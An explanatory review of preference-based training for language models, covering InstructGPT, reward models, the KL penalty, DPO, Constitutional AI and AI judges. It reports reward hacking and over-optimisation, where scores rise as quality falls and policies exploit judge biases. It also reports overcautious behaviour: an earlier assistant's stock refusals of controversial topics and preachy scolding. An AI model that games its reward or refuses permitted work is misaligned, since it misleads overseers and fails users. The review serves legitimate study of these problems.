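*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the backflip and the robot tasks succeeded even if people do not add up rewards. If people judge by regret while the program assumes that they judge by summed reward, the number that the network learns for each step approximates how much worse the action was than the best one available, rather than a reward. It is therefore 0 for the best action and negative for all others.

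An agent that treats these numbers as rewards still learns the right behaviour, because it can reach a total of 0 only by choosing the best action every time. It may learn faster. Potential-based shaping would produce the same numbers if the engineer knew the true value of every state and used it as the potential. This would fit the Enduro result, in which contractors gave credit for approaching a car before the agent had passed it.

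The explanation holds exactly only if the best action in every state scores 0, and a network trained on limited data won't meet this condition. If its errors give some loop a slightly positive total, the agent can repeat that loop forever, as in the loops that TAMER's trainers created by praising too much. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will try to finish even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues checked this in 1,080 simulated runs, comparing agents that added up the learned numbers with agents that took the action with the highest number. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total predicted which would do better.

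One remedy is to extend the clips past the end of an episode with steps that each have a reward of 0, which gives the network a fixed point for its scale. This reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that the summed-reward model is safe just because it usually works.

Sun, Shen and Ton defend simple models on different grounds in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024). They point out that a reward model for language-model answers only has to put the answers in the right order, not predict how often people will prefer one to another. If a program generates ten answers and keeps the one with the highest score, changing the scores without changing their order leads to the same choice. The Bradley-Terry model can provide this order, but so can an ordinary classifier that learns to label each answer as a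 winner or loser without seeing the answer it was paired with. They compared such methods in more than 12,000 training runs and found the classifier an effective and more flexible alternative.

This defence works well when the agent makes a single choice, but it does not extend to a robot that collects reward over many steps. Suppose one route earns 2 points on each of two steps and another earns 3 and then 0. The first is better, 4 points to 3. Squaring the rewards keeps the order of the individual steps, but the totals become 8 and 9, so the second route comes out ahead. The gamble between winning and losing has the same problem, because the agent has to average over outcomes, so it needs to know how far apart their rewards are.

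The defence also assumes that the learned order is correct. In the example of the two cars, summed reward and regret rank the clips in opposite orders, and no rescaling would reconcile them. The dispute matters less for language models, at least while training treats a complete answer as a single step, because there is then no sequence of rewards to add up and the two accounts of human preference largely coincide.

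### Fitting people to the model

A designer can try to get people to answer the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that describes people better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. They tried to change only how people turned what they wanted into a choice between two clips.

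In one experiment, people saw either the summed reward or the regret of each clip but were not told to use it. Both displays moved their choices significantly towards the preference model based on the displayed quantity, and agents trained on those choices generally did better. This shows that people's choices can be influenced, but the method is not useful in practice because it requires already knowing the true reward.

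The next experiment used only training. Ten people learned to calculate summed reward, ten learned to calculate regret, and ten received neither lesson. Each lesson made people's answers fit the corresponding model better. Learning from the regret group's answers also produced better agents, but learning from the summed-reward group's answers did not, even though these people were answering in the way the most common algorithm assumes.

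A real project would have to teach the rule on one task and use it on another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried this by moving people from the delivery van game to a spaceship game with different rewards. Training in summed reward carried over to the new game, but training in regret did not. People in the regret group reported more trouble concentrating and following the rule, and the researchers suspect that learning both the rule and a new game tired them out. Changing only the wording of the question takes far less effort, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

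## Human preferences in language models: InstructGPT

OpenAI built InstructGPT by applying the method behind the simulated backflip to text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had people rank answers from versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. They trained a reward model on the rankings and then optimised GPT-3 against it.

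GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. Asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more writing assignments about other characters, while InstructGPT wrote the story. Ouyang and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the difference, but they did not select among the models' answers.

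InstructGPT is now a historical system, but its three-stage training procedure became the standard form of RLHF, and later methods are easiest to understand as changes to it.

### One prompt, one answer, one score

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a program picks one according to those probabilities. The probability of a complete answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, written $\pi(y\mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

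The language model is therefore a policy. In training, the program draws a prompt, the model writes an answer, the reward model gives the whole answer one score, and the episode ends. The answer doesn't affect the next prompt, so the model cannot collect a small reward over and over, as the boat did in its lagoon. Adding a constant to every score is also harmless, because every episode contains exactly one answer.

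Neural networks usually learn by tracing an error back through the calculation to see how each parameter contributed to it. That doesn't work here, because picking a token isn't a smooth calculation. Reinforcement learning uses trial and error instead. The model writes answers, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. But one score for a whole answer doesn't show which sentence was good.

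### Summaries as a precursor

OpenAI researchers had already tried the approach on a narrower task. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens. Researchers usually trained models to imitate summaries written by people, but this method does not distinguish an invented fact from an unusual synonym, and the model also learns from the bad summaries in the data.

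In an earlier project of this kind, annotators had rated the model's summaries highly while the researchers thought them fairly poor. Stiennon and colleagues therefore worked closely with their annotators, giving them detailed instructions, answering their questions in a shared chat room, sending them regular feedback and monitoring agreement throughout. On a sample of comparisons, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

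The researchers collected about 65,000 comparisons. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, learned to write summaries that annotators preferred 61% of the time to those by the people who wrote the posts. For a model ten times as large that had only imitated human summaries, the figure was 43%.

Length explains part of this gain. The trained models wrote longer summaries, and adjusting for length lowered their scores by about five percentage points. The reward model was also biased towards longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the shorter version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

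### The three stages of InstructGPT

Summaries are a single task with a fairly clear purpose. InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, from story ideas to questions about code. Training had three stages:

1. *Demonstrations.* For about 13,000 prompts, GPT-3 learned to imitate model answers, most of them to prompts that annotators had also written. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning.
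2. *Rankings.* For each of about 33,000 prompts, an annotator ranked between four and nine answers. A reward model with 6 billion parameters learned to predict the rankings, using the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. *Reinforcement learning.* The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts for which there were no human judgements. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to raise the scores.

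OpenAI's customers supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for the third stage. They had typed these prompts into the Playground, a web page for trying out the company's models, where OpenAI notified them that it might use their input for training.

Ranking saves time because a ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so nine answers yield 36. These comparisons are not independent, however, because each answer appears in eight of them. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass through the data. They solved the problem by processing all the comparisons for a prompt at once.

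The third stage used the proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm. The model answers a batch of 512 prompts, and another network, the *value function*, estimates what score to expect. PPO makes the tokens in an answer more likely if the answer scored higher than expected and less likely if it scored lower. It also limits each update. Once a token's probability has moved about 20% in the intended direction, moving it further no longer improves the training objective. The limit is needed because a slightly older version of the model wrote the answers that were scored.

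PPO thus needs four networks: the model in training, a frozen copy of the original for comparison, the reward model and the value function. Fine-tuning the largest InstructGPT model still took less than 2% of the computation that had gone into training GPT-3.

### The annotators and their instructions

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing platform Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates on how often they agreed with the researchers about which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, and on how well they replied to delicate prompts. They also asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive language. The guidelines were 75% agreement and an average of 6 out of 7 for the written replies, but the final choice was subjective.

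Annotators rated each answer from 1 to 7 and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. Then they ranked all the answers to the prompt. In an early version of the labelling interface, they had to judge whether an answer was "potentially harmful". The researchers dropped this question because annotators had to speculate too much about how someone would use the text.

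The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group who had not taken the screening test agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening probably does not explain the agreement. The reward model predicted the choices of the annotators it was trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of other annotators with 69.6%. It therefore predicted an annotator's choice about as well as another annotator would have.

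Ouyang and colleagues used written instructions and a shared chat room to settle difficult cases. For borderline decisions in the final evaluations, they instructed annotators to choose the answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant trying to help them. The researchers acknowledge that they were partly training the model on their own preferences, because they wrote the instructions and answered the annotators' questions. A separate question is whether the contractors could represent users in general. Most comparisons also had only one annotator, so the data rarely showed where people disagreed.

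InstructGPT's habit of hedging may come from the instructions given to its annotators. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, the model answered that there was no way to predict the result accurately and listed several factors. Ouyang and colleagues had told annotators to reward answers that admit uncertainty, and they suspect that the reward model learned to favour hedging in general.

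### What the training gained and lost

On customers' prompts, annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was also given a few examples of following instructions. They even preferred the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to GPT-3 with 175 billion. Annotators who had produced no training data had similar preferences. GPT-3 had abilities that it did not apply to what users wanted. A modest amount of feedback changed this, so the preference for the small model does not mean that it had more knowledge.

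InstructGPT was also more factually accurate than GPT-3. In tasks such as summarising a given text, it added information that was not in the source 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

After reinforcement learning, the model did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag), and translating French into English. Ouyang and colleagues call such losses an "alignment tax". They reduced the losses by mixing some of GPT-3's original training, predicting the next word of ordinary text, into the third stage. The model then surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag but remained behind on the other three tests. A stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to its starting point, worked less well because it lowered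 the reward and never fully restored the reading scores.

InstructGPT also followed harmful instructions. When told to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3. The annotators' priorities help explain this. While producing training data, they had to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. This order changed only in the final evaluations.

### Helpful and harmless

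A month later, Bai, Jones and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried to train for both goals in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They collected two sets of comparisons from people chatting with a language model. In one, people asked for help and chose the more helpful of two responses. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more *harmful* response.

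Helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted so strongly that a reward model trained on data for one did much worse than chance on data for the other. A reward model trained on both could learn when each goal applied, and larger ones did this better. In the harmlessness data, people chose the more harmful response and the conversation continued from it, so conversations got steadily worse. This was useful for finding bad behaviour, but Bai and colleagues thought this approach made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They advised others to let people choose the better response.

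They also handled annotators differently from OpenAI. They mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that variety would make up for lighter checking. They selected annotators for the quality and variety of their conversations rather than for their agreement with the researchers.

| | Reddit summaries | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
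| Annotators | Contractors in regular contact with researchers | About 40 screened contractors | Crowdworkers, about 20 of whom supplied most of the early data |
| Standard of judgement | The researchers' idea of a good summary | Detailed written instructions | Mostly the workers' own |
| Agreement | 77% with researchers | 73% with one another | About 63% with researchers |

Agreement was lowest where the researchers gave the least guidance, although the tasks also differed. Close supervision can teach annotators the researchers' tastes along with the task, so high agreement does not mean that the judgements are right.

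Some errors had more to do with the workers' effort than their taste. Bai and colleagues told workers that lying isn't helpful, but the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. The reward model had a similar weakness. In a test the researchers wrote, it scored a fluent explanation of US presidential elections with the wrong number of electors much higher than an honest "I don't know".

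For about five weeks, Anthropic retrained the assistant roughly weekly and gave each new version to the crowdworkers, so that new comparisons covered its latest behaviour. The workers judged the resulting models significantly better. On a set of standard language tests, training for helpfulness and harmlessness hurt small models but improved the results of the 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models when the prompts contained no examples. The alignment tax therefore depends on model size and the choice of tests.

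### The KL penalty

InstructGPT's reward had a second part, which penalised the model for moving away from its state after the demonstrations. The full objective, leaving aside the mixed-in text prediction, is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}),\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

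Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the *reference model* (the frozen copy), and the averages are over prompts and the answers $\pi$ gives. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two models assign the same probability to every answer, and it grows as their probabilities diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from the reference model.

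Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B. The reference model gives A 80% of the time and B 20%. The reward model scores A at 0 and B at 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5.

| Policy | Probability of B | Expected reward | KL divergence | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Best policy | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Always B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.61 | 0.20 |

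Always giving the higher-scoring answer is no better than leaving the model alone, because the penalty cancels the gain. If $\beta$ were 0.1, the best policy would give B more than 99.9% of the time. InstructGPT used only 0.02, so the penalty for an answer that the trained model gives 1,000 times as often as the reference model is 0.02 × log 1,000, or about 0.14 points of reward.

Stiennon and colleagues had used the same penalty to discourage the model from settling on one kind of answer. They also wanted it to keep the answers similar to those used to train the reward model, whose scores are less trustworthy for other kinds of answers.

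### When the score rises and quality falls

To find out how far they could trust the reward model's scores, Stiennon and colleagues trained several models with progressively weaker penalties, which allowed more optimisation, and had annotators compare their summaries with human ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but further optimisation made them worse while the reward model predicted that they were getting better, a form of reward hacking called *over-optimisation*. Eventually, the reward model's scores were *negatively* correlated with what people preferred.

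Measuring overoptimisation precisely takes more human judgements than most projects can afford to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, treating its scores as the true measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised language models against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

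They optimised in two ways. One was PPO. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, where the language model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gold score follows

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\log d)$$

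where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and on the method of optimisation. Take $a=1$ and $b=0.3$ for best-of-n sampling, as an invented example. The gold score peaks at 0.83 when the program picks the best of about 43 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers it to 0.3, although by the proxy's scores these are the best answers of all. The formula for best-of-n passed a demanding test. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$.

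They suggest two causes. A proxy score is partly quality and partly error, so selecting the highest scores also selects answers whose errors happen to raise their scores. This makes the real gain smaller than it looks, an effect they associate with $a$, but it would not on its own make quality fall. The fall in quality, which they associate with $b$, probably comes from answers unlike any in the training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping.

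Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved the gold score, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did barely better than chance. Larger language models gained less from optimisation, and their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence as smaller models' scores.

The KL penalty helped less than expected. It raised proxy scores at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score, so its effect was like that of stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how much a model changes without making those changes better.

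Retraining the reward model on new answers addresses the direction in which the policy moves. If the same total distance $d$ is split into $k$ stages, each with a fresh reward model, the formula for reinforcement learning predicts an extra gain of $b\,d\log k$. This assumes that every stage behaves like the first, which Gao and colleagues had not tested, but the prediction gives a reason for Anthropic's weekly updates.

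The biggest limitation is that the experiment treats the gold model as right by definition. It therefore covers errors in predicting the labels but not errors in the labels themselves, as when a person wrongly believed that the robot hand had grasped the object.

Gao and colleagues found no simple law for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. With $M$ comparisons and a maximum KL divergence of $K$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

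$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

This is because $M$ comparisons can provide information about at most $2M$ answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so it raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The formula also implies that the penalty should be set so that the permitted divergence grows with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Allowing less divergence wastes data, while allowing more risks over-optimisation. The law closely fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, but these comparisons again came from a reward model instead of people.

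### Direct preference optimisation

PPO is a complicated way to maximise an objective that has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) used that solution in *Direct Preference Optimization* to train a language model directly on comparisons. The derivation of direct preference optimisation (DPO) has four steps.

*Solve the objective.* For any reward $r$, the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

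$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

In the example with two answers, A's weight is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and B's is 0.2 × e² = 1.48, so B's share is 1.48/2.28 = 0.65, as in the table. This policy is the best in general because the objective for one prompt can be written in terms of $\pi^*$ as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero when $\pi=\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

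*Turn the formula round.* The scaling factor $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can calculate it for real text. But solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ is the same for both and cancels when we subtract. In the example, the probabilities alone give 0.5 × [log(0.65/0.20) − log(0.35/0.80)] = 1.0, which is the difference between the two scores.

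*Fit the policy to the comparisons.* Put this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula, replace $\pi^*$ with the model in training, and make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If $y_w$ is the answer people preferred, $y_l$ the other one and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, the loss to minimise is

$$-\log\sigma\big(s(y_w)-s(y_l)\big),\qquad\text{where } s(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

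To calculate $s$, the program needs only the probabilities that two language models give to an answer already in the dataset, so it doesn't have to generate new answers during training. The ratio of the two probabilities replaces the reward model. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely, and the change is largest where the model ranks the pair wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model could degenerate.

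### PPO or DPO?

In Rafailov and colleagues' own tests, DPO did at least as well as PPO. On Reddit summaries, people preferred its output to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4, acting as judge, also rated it higher on news articles, which neither method had trained on. However, the models had at most 6 billion parameters, and the comparison for dialogue was weak because the researchers could not get a public PPO model to do better than a base language model without preference training. They compared DPO with best-of-128 sampling instead.

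Later work identified several weaknesses in DPO. Its equivalence to RLHF holds at the exact optimum, but real datasets cover few of the possible answers. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) gives an example with three answers, one of which the reference model never produces.

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A policy that DPO can produce | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| The policy that PPO produces | 1 | 0 | 0 |

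If people only compared answers 1 and 2 and preferred answer 1, DPO's loss reaches its minimum once answer 2 has a probability of zero. The loss doesn't stop the remaining probability from going to answer 3. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) points out that PPO avoids this because it applies the KL penalty to the answers the model actually gives, and the penalty for answer 3 would be infinite.

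Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which do not use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' curve also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold score. Correcting for answer length did not solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) adds that no theory guarantees how much the expected reward rises when DPO's loss falls. It also lists as an advantage that DPO can learn from answers written by any model.

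However, the recorded answers become less relevant as the model changes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a compromise called *online DPO*, in which the current model writes several answers to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains the model on the best and the worst before the cycle repeats. Unlike standard DPO, this requires a reward model and sampling, but it still doesn't need PPO's value function.

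The evidence on whether fresh answers help is mixed. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies suggesting that online training often gives better results than training on fixed pairs. *CroCo* (2026) found the opposite when transferring preference training between languages. Ordinary DPO rose to about 0.6 above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO remained within 0.2 of it. The paper's explanation is that online DPO kept optimising against the reward model's live scores and amplified its biases, whereas ordinary DPO used the reward model only once, to label the data.

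These results are compatible if the benefit of fresh answers depends on who or what judges them. When people judge new answers, as at Anthropic, their judgments can correct a reward model's mistakes, but when the same fixed reward model judges them, the policy gets more chances to exploit those mistakes. So neither algorithm is better in general. DPO is the simpler choice for a good fixed dataset, while PPO and online DPO are more attractive when the reward model is reliable or people keep updating it.

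### Is DPO still RLHF?

Rafailov and colleagues call DPO "RL-free" and present it as an alternative to RLHF. The model learns from a fixed set of examples, much like a spam filter, rather than by trying out answers and learning from their scores, which is what reinforcement learning ordinarily means.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) includes DPO in RLHF. It divides the field into two-stage methods, which train a reward model and then a policy, and one-stage methods such as DPO. The argument for including DPO is that it starts from the same human comparisons, makes the same assumption about how people choose, and has the same objective as the two-stage methods, differing only in how it reaches the optimum.

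Whether DPO counts as RLHF depends on what is being studied. For someone studying the annotators it does, because tired or biased judgements affect it as they affect other RLHF methods. It doesn't for someone studying exploration, because the model never discovers an answer that was missing from the data. DPO also has less opportunity to fail as the robot hand did, because the hand found its trick by trying many movements and DPO learns only from recorded examples.

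### Preference training in 2026

Developers now go beyond InstructGPT's three stages. Lambert's (2026) December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, lists preference training as one of three main methods for turning a base model into a useful one, along with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the result. Developers train in many rounds. In each, the latest model writes new answers, a reward model or another language model scores them, and developers use PPO, DPO or a simple selection of the best answers to improve the model. Some developers train a specialist model for each field and then train a single final model to imitate the specialists.

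Reinforcement learning has grown considerably. Lambert cites an estimate that post-training, which is all training after the initial training on text, rose from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026. But the large runs he describes train agents in about a million simulated environments, so the figure doesn't measure how important human preferences are.

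Collecting those preferences remains slow and expensive. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes a small contract with a data company that costs about $500,000 and delivers weekly batches over six weeks. Teams often discard much of the early data because its quality is poor. They also want comparisons of answers from their own current model, or a closely related one, so a dataset loses value as the model improves. Small changes to the interface may affect what people choose, but researchers have not studied this well.

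As a result, many new teams skip human annotators and use AI feedback or ready-made reward models. The leading companies combine human and AI judgements in proportions they do not publish.

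## AI feedback in place of human labels: Constitutional AI

In December 2022, eight months after describing its helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic published a way to train a model to avoid harm without human labels about harm. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced those labels with AI feedback, in which a language model judged answers by following a short list of written principles called a constitution.

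Anthropic had a practical reason to try AI feedback. Its earlier assistant often refused to discuss controversial subjects, and after one objectionable question it could keep giving stock refusals for the rest of the conversation. Crowdworkers had rewarded these refusals. Anthropic would have had to collect new labels to change what was rewarded, but it could change a written principle in minutes.

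### From principle to training pair

The constitution contained 16 principles for revising answers and another 16 for comparing them. In one of Bai and colleagues' examples, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi.

1. *Answer.* A model that RLHF has trained only to be helpful recommends an app for the job.
2. *Criticise.* The program draws a revision principle at random, and the same model has to identify what is harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be illegal.
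3. *Revise.* The model rewrites the answer, which now advises against the idea and warns of legal trouble. The program runs four rounds of criticism and revision for each prompt.
4. *Imitate.* A language model with no training beyond predicting text learns to imitate the revised answers, along with helpful answers to ordinary requests.
5. *Compare.* This newly trained model writes two answers to a harmful prompt. A separate *feedback model* reads them with a comparison principle, such as choosing what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". It then has to pick A or B.
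6. *Reinforce.* A reward model learns from these choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model from step 4 against its scores.

To follow one comparison into the training data, suppose that answer A refuses to help with the wifi but names a hacking tool, while answer B refuses and suggests asking the neighbour for the password. The feedback model gives "A" a probability of 0.1 as the next token and "B" a probability of 0.4, with the rest spread over other tokens. The program rescales the two numbers to add up to 1, which gives 0.2 and 0.8. The training pair therefore consists of the two answers and an 80% preference for B. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model fits this label best when

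$$r(B)-r(A)=\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}\approx 1.39$$

If the label were just "B wins", the loss would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew. Graded labels gave much better results. But when the feedback model reasoned in writing before choosing, the probabilities it gave were almost always close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues therefore restricted them to between 40% and 60%, which limits the best-fitting gap to log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Without this restriction, the trained models gave more extreme answers.

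### Which labels stayed human

The reward model learned harmlessness from 182,831 AI comparisons and helpfulness from 135,296 human ones. The helpful model that wrote the first answers, the criticisms and the revisions had also been trained with human feedback. People wrote the principles and the worked examples given to the models. They also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a language model generated the other 140,335.

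Crowdworkers also judged the models by chatting with two at a time and choosing the better response at each step. The researchers converted these choices into scores under Elo, the rating system used in chess. They collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 versions of the models. At a given level of helpfulness, models trained with AI feedback were less harmful than those trained with human feedback alone, and they were almost never evasive. When asked how to get rid of homeless people, the older assistant declined to respond, while the new one objected to the wording and discussed housing and treatment.

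This comparison of human and AI labels favored the AI labels. Bai and colleagues told the evaluators to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, but the annotators whose labels had trained the older type of assistant had no such instruction. The experiment shows that the method works, but human labels collected under the new instructions might have worked just as well.

AI feedback did not prevent reward hacking either. Models trained for too long scolded users or added stock reassurances such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage preachy or overreactive answers, which seemed to help.

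### Human and AI labels side by side

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google directly compared reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) with RLHF. They took OpenAI's existing human comparisons of Reddit summaries and Anthropic's of helpful and harmless responses, and had a large language model, PaLM 2 L, label the same pairs. They trained a reward model on each set of labels and used each one to train a much smaller language model. Three people then rated the results for each of about 2,000 inputs.

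| Human evaluation | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning | 73% | 71% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 59% |
| Helpful responses preferred to those of the model before reinforcement learning | 64% | 63% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 61% | 61% |
| Responses rated harmless (64% before reinforcement learning) | 76% | 88% |

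In direct comparisons, people preferred the AI-feedback model's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful responses 52% of the time. Neither rate differed significantly from chance, but the model's lead in harmlessness was significant.

Policies trained with AI labels were as good as those trained with human labels, even though their reward models were less accurate. On summaries, the reward model trained on AI labels predicted people's choices 74.2% of the time, compared with 79.3% for the one trained on human labels. For helpfulness, the figures were 67.8% and 76.0%. A reward model's accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn from it.

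The large judge may simply have passed some of its ability on to the small model. Lee and colleagues tested this by using a judge of the same size as the model in training, and people still preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. That figure rose to 74% when the judge replaced the reward model and scored each summary from 1 to 10 during training, perhaps because a reward model can become outdated.

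The study compared AI feedback with two existing datasets of human labels, not with the best labels people could provide. An AI judge also helped choose which version of each trained model went to the evaluators, including the models trained on human feedback.

### The work that people still do

When a model labels the data, people still write the principles, choose the model, word its prompt and check samples of its labels. These choices affect the labels as much as instructions to annotators do. For summaries, PaLM 2 L agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time with the best prompt, while the smallest model in the family agreed 62.7% of the time. Adding eight worked examples to one of the prompts lowered PaLM 2 L's agreement from 77.4% to 69.8%.

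AI labels are much cheaper than human labels. Lee and colleagues estimated that comparing two summaries cost $0.06 with GPT-4 at 2023 prices and $0.67 with a human annotator, excluding the cost of training annotators or setting up the AI system.

It is less clear whether AI feedback is also more consistent. The judge's 78% agreement is slightly higher than the 73% to 77% that OpenAI had measured among its annotators and researchers, but Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier.

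Written principles are easier to inspect than labels, since nobody can read tens of thousands of comparisons and summarise what they reward. But reading the principles doesn't show how the judge applies them. The model's written criticisms are an unreliable guide, because Bai and colleagues found that they were often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions still tended to be less harmful, and large models revised almost as well without writing a criticism first.

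The method also means that people interact with the model less. Fewer workers have to provoke it into writing harmful text, but developers may release models that few people have observed closely. The researchers described their choice of principles as fairly ad hoc and recommended that a wider group of people develop future versions.

### Biases of AI judges

An AI judge learns from human writing, and often from human feedback, so it can reproduce people's biases. It can also add others. Random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but the reward model learns a consistent bias. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) warns that a policy may then learn to exploit the judge's biases instead of improving its answers.

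A preference for length may come partly from human data. The reward model in OpenAI's summary project learned from human comparisons and overrated long summaries. Research reviewed in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) shows that AI judges and reward models both favour longer responses. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that length caused more problems than the order of the answers for judges that handle both images and text.

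The order of the options can also matter a great deal. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four judges each compared 1,200 pairs in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, GPT-OSS-120b chose the same position both times in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

Lee and colleagues used a simple remedy for this bias. They asked the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers, and averaged the results. If a judge gives whichever answer comes first a 70% preference, each answer gets 70% once and 30% once, so the label becomes 50% and the reward model doesn't learn a false preference from the pair. Swapping cannot correct a preference for length, because the longer answer is longer in both positions.

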